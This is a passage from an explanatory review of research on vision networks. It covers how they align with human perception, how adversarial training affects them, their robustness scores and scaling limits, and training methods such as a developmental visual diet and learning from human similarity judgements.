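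*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent scores. ViT-22B is a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, and Imagen is an image generator that researchers adapted to classify pictures. All three date from 2022 or 2023.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
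| People | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 and enlarged again | 0.35 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures blurred | 0.37 | 72% |

Imagen's high score had led other researchers to suggest that learning to generate pictures makes a network's perception more human. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen first shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they shrank OpenCLIP's input the same way, it scored higher than Imagen without retraining. Blurring the input worked even better and halved the remaining gap between Imagen and people.

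The reason may be that people in these experiments could not see the fine detail either. They saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, and human vision is less sensitive to fine patterns shown so briefly. Wolff's group chose the blur strength by its score on the benchmark, which somewhat favours the blur. But when they filtered the pictures with a human sensitivity curve measured in 1979, error consistency was almost as high, at 0.365. That result is more convincing because nobody had fitted the curve to these pictures.

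Some of the improvement may come just from matching human accuracy. An observer who makes no errors has an error consistency of zero, so a network that becomes much more accurate than people must eventually score lower. Blurring reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78% to the human level of 72%. Based on these averages, the original accuracy gap lowers the highest possible score only from 1 to 0.84, so closing it probably explains part of the gain but not all.

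The size of the remaining gap is also unclear. Other researchers estimated agreement between people at about 0.39, which would put the blurred network almost level with humans. But Wolff's group calculated that an ideal set of answers could reach 0.674, presumably because it could follow the majority more closely than any one person does.

### Which pictures look alike

Similarity judgements reveal more about how an observer organises pictures than a single label does. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler et al., 2023) compared networks with people who had picked the odd one out of three pictures. The two pictures with the most similar activations were treated as a pair, and the third as the network's odd one out. The training data and training task affected agreement with people much more than the network's design or size did. A bigger or more accurate classifier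 does not necessarily group things more like people do.

Many networks rely heavily on texture, so it is a natural case to test. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) examined 12 networks using 5,640 pictures that people had sorted into 47 classes, such as "striped" and "blotchy". They described each picture's texture by measuring how strongly pairs of features in a layer occur together, regardless of position. They then used a computer to sort these descriptions into 47 groups and compared the groups with the human classes.

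Identifying which of 47 equally common classes a picture belongs to takes log₂ 47, or about 5.5, bits of information. The best groupings recovered about 2.7 bits, roughly half. So networks can rely on texture and still organise textures differently from people. However, the 2.7-bit figure depends on the sorting method, and a classifier trained on the same descriptions might recover more. The human classes can also overlap, since labellers could give one picture several descriptions.

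The networks with more human-like texture groups did not score higher on Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares networks with neural recordings and behaviour in object recognition. The correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.03. With only 12 networks, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.6 to be statistically significant, so de Paolis and colleagues could have missed a moderate relationship.

### Learning to name pictures or to model them

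A discriminative network learns which label goes with a picture, while a generative one learns which pictures are likely to occur. Comparisons between them are hard to interpret because the networks usually also differ in size, design and training data. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept all of these fixed and varied only the balance between the two goals. Apart from a factor that keeps the terms on a similar scale, their networks maximised

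α · log p(picture) + (1 − α) · log p(label given picture).

The network learns only to classify when α = 0 and only to model pictures when α = 1. The group trained 11 networks across this range and compared them with people on six tests, including judgements of image similarity and surface gloss, error consistency, and the parts of a picture that matter for recognition. The best match on every test came at an intermediate α, ranging from 0.3 for the important parts of a picture to 0.8 for human uncertainty about ambiguous images.

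This result is less decisive than it sounds. If the best of the 11 networks on each test were picked at random, it would fall between the two extremes of α on all six tests about 30% of the time. A purely generative network also never learns to name objects, so it is bound to do badly on tests that require a label. It is more informative that agreement with people often rose and fell fairly smoothly as α changed.

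The best mixed networks still had lower error consistency than Imagen. This is compatible with Wolff's explanation of Imagen's score, because a moderate amount of generative training can help even if Imagen scored higher because of small pictures. Chang Ortega and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which image generators matched people's odd-one-out choices no better than ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

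### How fair are these comparisons?

A network receives the whole picture at full resolution, whereas human vision is sharp only in about the central five degrees of the visual field. A person may fail to respond to a fine pattern because the eye never transmitted it, rather than because the brain judged it irrelevant. Elsayed's blurring layer and Wolff's filters reduce this difference, but most comparisons do not account for it.

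Showing people a picture briefly, followed by noise, limits eye movements and feedback from later visual areas to earlier ones. This makes their vision more like the processing of a network that handles a picture in a single pass, but it also makes them see worse than they do in everyday life. With longer viewing, people start to move their eyes around the picture, and they make so few errors that lapses of attention account for many of them and error consistency becomes unreliable.

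Elsayed and colleagues suggested that feedback might protect people who have time to look. Feedback connections in the visual cortex far outnumber those that carry signals forward. They also raised the possibility that people remain vulnerable, but to perturbations that researchers cannot find using networks without feedback. Gaziv's results are some evidence against time as the main protection, since varying the exposure between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how well the perturbations worked. Veerabadran and colleagues mention other differences between people and networks that could matter, such as people's richer visual experience and their use of vision for many tasks besides naming objects.

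The largest inequality may be access to the system under attack, since an attacker has to use perturbations developed on networks to attack a person. A fairer comparison is between people and a second network that the attacker has not seen. In Gaziv's experiment, people needed perturbations about twice as large as a second robust network did. Even this comparison favours people, because the second network had the same design and training data as the first and so resembled it far more than a person does.

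A better model of the target can make an attack much stronger. In the monkey experiment, the effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days, as the training data from the recordings increased from about 20,000 to 100,000 samples. Nobody has yet run a comparable search on humans, so the sensitivity measured in humans is only a lower limit.

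## What changes when networks are trained to be stable or to see more like people

If networks are fragile because they rely on faint patterns, training that makes those patterns useless should make them more stable and change what they detect. If they are fragile because they neglect shape, teaching them to use shape should also make them more stable. Researchers have tried both kinds of training, and have also trained networks on human judgements of which pictures look alike.

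### Training against the worst perturbation

Adversarial training in its standard form, which Madry and colleagues introduced in 2017, looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average, over training examples (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The inner maximization looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most for the current weights, and the outer minimization looks for the weights that keep this worst-case loss lowest. Nobody can solve either part exactly for a deep network, so training alternates between approximate versions of them. For each batch of images, the program searches for harmful perturbations with about ten gradient steps from a random start, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The next batch needs a new search because the weights have changed. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment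 Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that such an iteration takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

In the solvable case of Ilyas and colleagues, a pattern's weight is its class average divided by its variance. Adversarial training in effect adds the same amount to every variance, so it should shrink the weights of low-variance patterns most. In the cat and dog example, the faint checkerboard has a weight of 0.01/0.005² = 400, and the broad light and dark pattern has a weight of 0.2/0.1² = 20. If adversarial training adds a variance of 0.001, the checkerboard loses nearly all its influence as its weight falls to about 10, while the broad pattern's weight falls only to about 18.

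### Gradients that look like objects

For a single weighted sum, the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels is the list of weights. A classifier that has dropped faint patterns should therefore have gradients that look meaningful to people. Tsipras and colleagues found this in deep networks, where the gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other prominent parts of the picture. Changing a picture far enough along a robust network's gradient made it recognisable to people as the target class.

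Engstrom and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), tried to recover pictures from their activations. They adjusted noise or an unrelated picture until its activations in the second-to-last layer matched those for a chosen photograph, as in the search for metamers. The result still looked like the starting picture with an ordinary network, but it looked like the chosen photograph with an adversarially trained one, even if the photograph showed something outside the training classes. Robust networks still don't fully match human perception, since people recognise their metamers less well than photographs.

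Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, proposed a geometric explanation for such gradients. Like Shamir and colleagues, they assumed that natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface. The gradient at an image then has one component along the surface, towards other natural images, and one off it, towards noise. If the output is ten times as sensitive along the surface as off it, the gradient lies within 6° of the surface and looks like a difference between natural images.

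The best possible classifier is provably stable off the surface, because the label depends only on where an image lies on the surface. In experiments, the networks that were most stable off the surface also tended to have gradients most like those of an image generator. But training too strongly for stability also suppressed the networks' response to real differences between images, which lowered accuracy and made the gradients less meaningful.

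If Srinivas and colleagues are right, a network that doesn't share people's concepts can still have recognisable gradients, as long as its output doesn't respond to changes that never occur in photographs.

### What happens to the activations

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, measured two properties of a network's activations on CIFAR-10: the distance between the activations for a picture and its attacked copy, and how evenly the activations for different pictures spread out in activation space. Adversarial training brought each picture and its attacked copy closer together, but it also made the activations for different pictures less varied. One would expect this if the network had dropped many of its features.

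To see which directions in activation space an attack uses, they also ranked the directions by how much clean images vary along them and kept only the top few. In one adversarially trained network, keeping 14 directions preserved 99% of its accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy on attacked images was highest with nine, and adding more eventually lowered it. The attacks apparently worked largely along directions in which ordinary images vary little, as Tanay and Griffin's account would suggest. But this is not evidence that keeping nine directions is a good defence, because an attacker who knew which directions had been removed might find others to use.

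Stability does not seem to require a loss of variety. Huang and colleagues added a term to adversarial training that pulls the classifier's activations for attacked images towards those of a diffusion model, which generates images. In a network trained without generated images, this raised accuracy on clean images from 84.6% to 89.2% and accuracy on attacked images from 55.3% to 57.7%. In a similar network, the number of directions needed to preserve accuracy rose from 14 to 42.

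The choice of target affected robust accuracy, which was 64.1% with the generator's activations as the target, 63.4% with no target, and 62.6% with activations from a network of the same design that had learned to classify noisy pictures instead of generating clean ones. Training on noisy pictures is therefore not enough to produce useful target activations. Sparse autoencoders also reconstructed the activations more easily after training with the generator, which extends the result that Gorton and Lewis interpreted as a sign of reduced superposition.

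A second study from 2026, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, found hardly any change in a network's features, but it tested a much weaker intervention. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned a standard vision transformer on 10,000 ImageNet pictures altered with ordinary blur or random noise. They call this adversarial fine-tuning, although they did not use gradients to choose the alterations. They made six versions of the network, three for blur and three for noise, at increasing strengths.

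Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3%. It left accuracy on noisy pictures almost unchanged, and fine-tuning on noise did not improve accuracy on blurred ones. Accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed about the same. To see where the improvement arose, Gao and colleagues applied the network's final classifier to the activations of each earlier layer. After fine-tuning, the correct class tended to rank first at an earlier layer, and the advantage over the original network appeared mainly in the middle and late layers.

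They then trained sparse autoencoders on the second-to-last transformer layer and compared the active entries for each picture and its blurred copy. The similarities had nearly the same distribution before and after fine-tuning, even though the network had become better at naming blurred pictures. The ten-point improvement might have needed only small adjustments to how the network combines existing features, and autoencoder readings are too unstable to rule out subtler changes. The result also fits the general pattern that training on random changes gives narrow protection. Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, found that training with noise barely helped their digit classifier.

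### The cost in ordinary accuracy

If fragile patterns help predict the label, a network that stops using them should make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones to measure how many more. The last column of the table includes only robust networks that could be matched with a published accuracy for an ordinary network of exactly the same design.

| Test | Mean accuracy, clean images | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of clean accuracy, same design |
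|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The gap is wider when robust networks are compared with the best ordinary classifiers of any design. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary classifier is 99.5% accurate and the most robust network 93.6%, so the robust network makes about 13 times as many errors. Not all of this gap is due to adversarial training, because the designs also differ. However, some of the robust networks had extra training data, which probably reduced the losses shown in the table.

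Part of the accuracy that networks lose on clean images under adversarial training is due to a shortage of data, not the loss of fragile patterns. In the CIFAR-10 results that Huang and colleagues collected, a network that also trained on 20 million generated images reached 92.4% accuracy on clean images and 67.3% robust accuracy. A slightly deeper network trained without the generated images reached 84.6% and 55.3%. More data cannot improve both figures like this in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues. Photographs evidently contain more stable information about the label than adversarial training extracts from the original 50,000 pictures.

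### Scaling up, and the current scores

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the problem for CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images and fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. B and E also depend on how realistic the generated images are.

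According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for its training set. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, did about one percentage point better. The study's largest network, trained on 500 million samples, reached a robust accuracy of 73.71%, up from the previous record of 71.07%.

But the formula also predicted that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, even with perfect training images. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. The record-setting network used a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extends the fitted curve to nearly a billion times more compute. It also assumes that nobody finds a better design or training method. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about where the ceiling is, though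 it is still a good reason not to rely on scale alone.

The next improvement came from changing a network after training. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes a method that replaces activations close to their average with that average, so that small fluctuations do not reach the next layer. The method raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson's network to 75.28%, which was still the highest CIFAR-10 score in Bunzel's comparison in July 2026. It also produced the highest ImageNet score in that comparison, 62.12%, though networks trained on far larger image collections have done better. In 2026, Huang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network, a vision transformer, reached 72.03%.

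These scores depend on how thoroughly one searches for perturbations. With 50 gradient steps, Bartoldson's network scored 76.36% before the change and 78.21% after it. Those results are about three points higher than under the leaderboard's stronger set of searches, a larger difference than the 1.85 points gained from the change.

### Perturbed pictures that people also misread

The predicted ceiling of 90% led Bartoldson and colleagues to check whether the remaining errors were really errors. Their best network had misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures after perturbation. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to name the object in each of these. The people's accuracy was about 25% lower on the perturbed pictures than on the originals. Assuming they would have named the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test would have been 90.46%, almost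 the same as the predicted ceiling.

A perturbed picture counted as valid if at least two of the four raters named it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the perturbation had created something that looked like the wrong class. The rest no longer showed anything clearly.

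So a perturbation within the 8/255 limit can change what a picture shows, at least when the picture is 32 pixels wide and the attack targets a robust network. Most faint noise has little effect on a robust network, so a successful perturbation probably has to change something visible, as the larger perturbations of Gaziv and colleagues do.

The agreement between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling may be partly a coincidence. The raters were few, knew the project and made mistakes even on some of the original pictures. They would surely have misread some of the 7,371 pictures they never saw, which would lower the human figure. The invalid pictures explain only a small part of the network's failures. Excluding them raises its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, so it still misclassifies about one in five pictures that people can recognize.

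### A developmental visual diet

Other researchers have tried to make networks see more like people by changing what they see during training. Newborn babies have blurry vision and poor sensitivity to contrast and colour, and all three improve over years. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, compressed the first 25 years of this development into one training run. In the main version, each pass through the training pictures stands for two months of life. Before the network receives a picture, the program changes it in three ways according to the simulated age:

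- It blurs the picture to match visual acuity at that age. For a picture 224 pixels wide, an acuity of 20/600 means a blur with a standard deviation of about 9 pixels, and normal adult acuity one of 0.3 pixels.
- It splits the picture into spatial frequencies and deletes the weak ones. The threshold is P·β·(1 − C)/max(t/λ, 1), where P is the strength of the strongest frequency, C is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, t is the age in months, and β and λ are constants.
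- It mixes the colour picture with a grey copy, and the share of colour grows with age.

Lu and colleagues trained three versions of a ResNet-50 on 1.5 million photographs in 565 classes, adjusting the constants and the speed of development. They tested all of them on unaltered, sharp pictures. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The version tuned for accuracy had a shape bias of 0.70 and an accuracy of 65.0%. The balanced version reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy. The version tuned for shape reached 0.90, close to the 0.96 of adults.

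Lu and colleagues also tested shape recognition directly, using pictures in which the layout of a scene forms a hidden shape. The version that favoured shape, now trained on ImageNet, found the shape 36.2% of the time, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 21.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the large vision-language models tested. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures found it 14.3% of the time, despite having a high shape bias. The visual diet therefore improved the recognition of whole shapes more than stylised training did.

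Blur mattered less than expected. In this comparison, networks that experienced only the development of acuity had a shape bias of 0.41, compared with 0.73 for contrast sensitivity alone and 0.85 for all three changes together. The contrast step deletes faint components of a picture, both coarse and fine, so it removes many of the weak patterns that ordinary training picks up. This fits the idea that networks neglect shape partly because they can learn so much from faint patterns, though the experiment was not designed to test it.

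The order of the changes also mattered. Lu and colleagues shuffled the simulated ages, so that the network saw the same mixture of altered pictures but not in developmental order. Its shape bias was then lower from a simulated age of about 20 months onwards.

The balanced version was also more stable. It was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on noisy, blurred and bad-weather pictures at the highest strengths tested. Its accuracy was 40% under the strongest single-step attack, compared with 17% for the ordinary network, and 39% under repeated gradient steps, compared with 11%. Ordinary networks normally fall to about zero accuracy under repeated gradient steps at the standard limits, so these attacks were probably milder than the usual benchmark's, and the scores are not comparable with those on RobustBench.

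### Learning which pictures look alike

One can also train a network on people's judgements directly. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues did this in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), using choices of the odd one out of three pictures. Let s₁₂, s₁₃ and s₂₃ be the similarities between the activations for each pair. The model's probability of treating pictures 1 and 2 as the matching pair is

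exp(s₁₂) / [exp(s₁₂) + exp(s₁₃) + exp(s₂₃)].

With similarities of 3, 1 and 1, for example, this is 79%. Training raises the probability of the pair that people chose.

Human choices are too few to retrain a large network, so the group first fitted a teacher network to them. They then used the teacher to predict people's choices for a very large number of new triplets, and trained other networks to reproduce those predictions. Afterwards, these networks agreed better with people on several kinds of similarity judgement, especially about broad categories such as animals and vehicles, which ordinary training had not organised as people do. They were also better at learning from few examples and classifying unusual photographs.

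Closer agreement with people can therefore make a network more useful. These tests don't establish that it removes adversarial fragility, because they measured robustness to unfamiliar images rather than to perturbations deliberately chosen to cause errors.

### Do the two goals coincide?

Training networks to be stable gives them some human-like features. In 2020, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte generated digits and small pictures that two networks classified differently. When only one of the networks was adversarially trained, people's classifications tended to match that network's. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) also cites a 2026 study in which images made with robust networks controlled the activity of neurons in primates better than images made with ordinary networks.

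Salvatore and colleagues found a similar trend with a different method. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network was over 90% confident that the image belonged to a given class. They repeated this many times and measured how many directions the resulting images varied in. The images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and in about 250 for the most robust networks. Photographs of one class vary in only about 10. In the most robust networks, the images for a few classes were recognisable horses, dogs and deer instead of noise.

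The comparison somewhat exaggerates the trend. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they classify correctly, so a 90% threshold is much stricter for them than for ordinary networks. The figure for photographs also doesn't measure human recognition, since people can recognise a horse in a sketch or a very noisy picture too.

Reznik and colleagues tested four robust networks, adversarially trained on ImageNet, on pictures that people can name. For each pair of networks, they searched an image generator's outputs for pictures that one network confidently put in one class and the other in another, such as "lion" and "golden retriever". The generator kept the pictures from turning into noise. Sixty people then each chose between the two classes for some of the 1,008 pictures, and each picture received ten judgements.

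On pictures designed to make two networks disagree, the four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. Each choice a person made matched one of the two networks and not the other, so the scores had to average about 50%. They show only that none of the four networks was clearly closer to people than the others.

The results for 17 other robust networks are more informative because these networks had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks were a little over halfway between chance and human agreement. The pictures came from a search for disagreement between robust networks, so the gap on ordinary photographs is probably smaller. But people agreed on these pictures fairly easily, so the networks' class boundaries must fall in places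 where people's do not.

Evidence that human-like features bring stability is also mixed. The visual diet improved both shape bias and resistance to attacks, and the development of contrast sensitivity contributed most to both. A preference for shape may have made the network stable, or removing faint patterns from the training pictures may have caused both effects separately. Adversarial training partly separates the two effects. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, adversarially trained networks resisted gradient attacks well without coming near the human level of shape bias, and they were only about half as accurate as the balanced version under one kind of random noise.

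Mummadi and colleagues tried to separate the effect of shape bias from that of varied styles in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021). They trained networks on combinations of natural pictures, edge maps and stylised pictures, so that the two could change independently. Stylised pictures made the networks more resistant to noise and blur, but shape bias had no clear relationship with resistance. The researchers concluded that the variety of styles had produced the stability and that the higher shape bias was a by-product. Their tests covered only noise, blur and similar damage, so they do not show whether a preference for shape protects a network against perturbations chosen with gradients.
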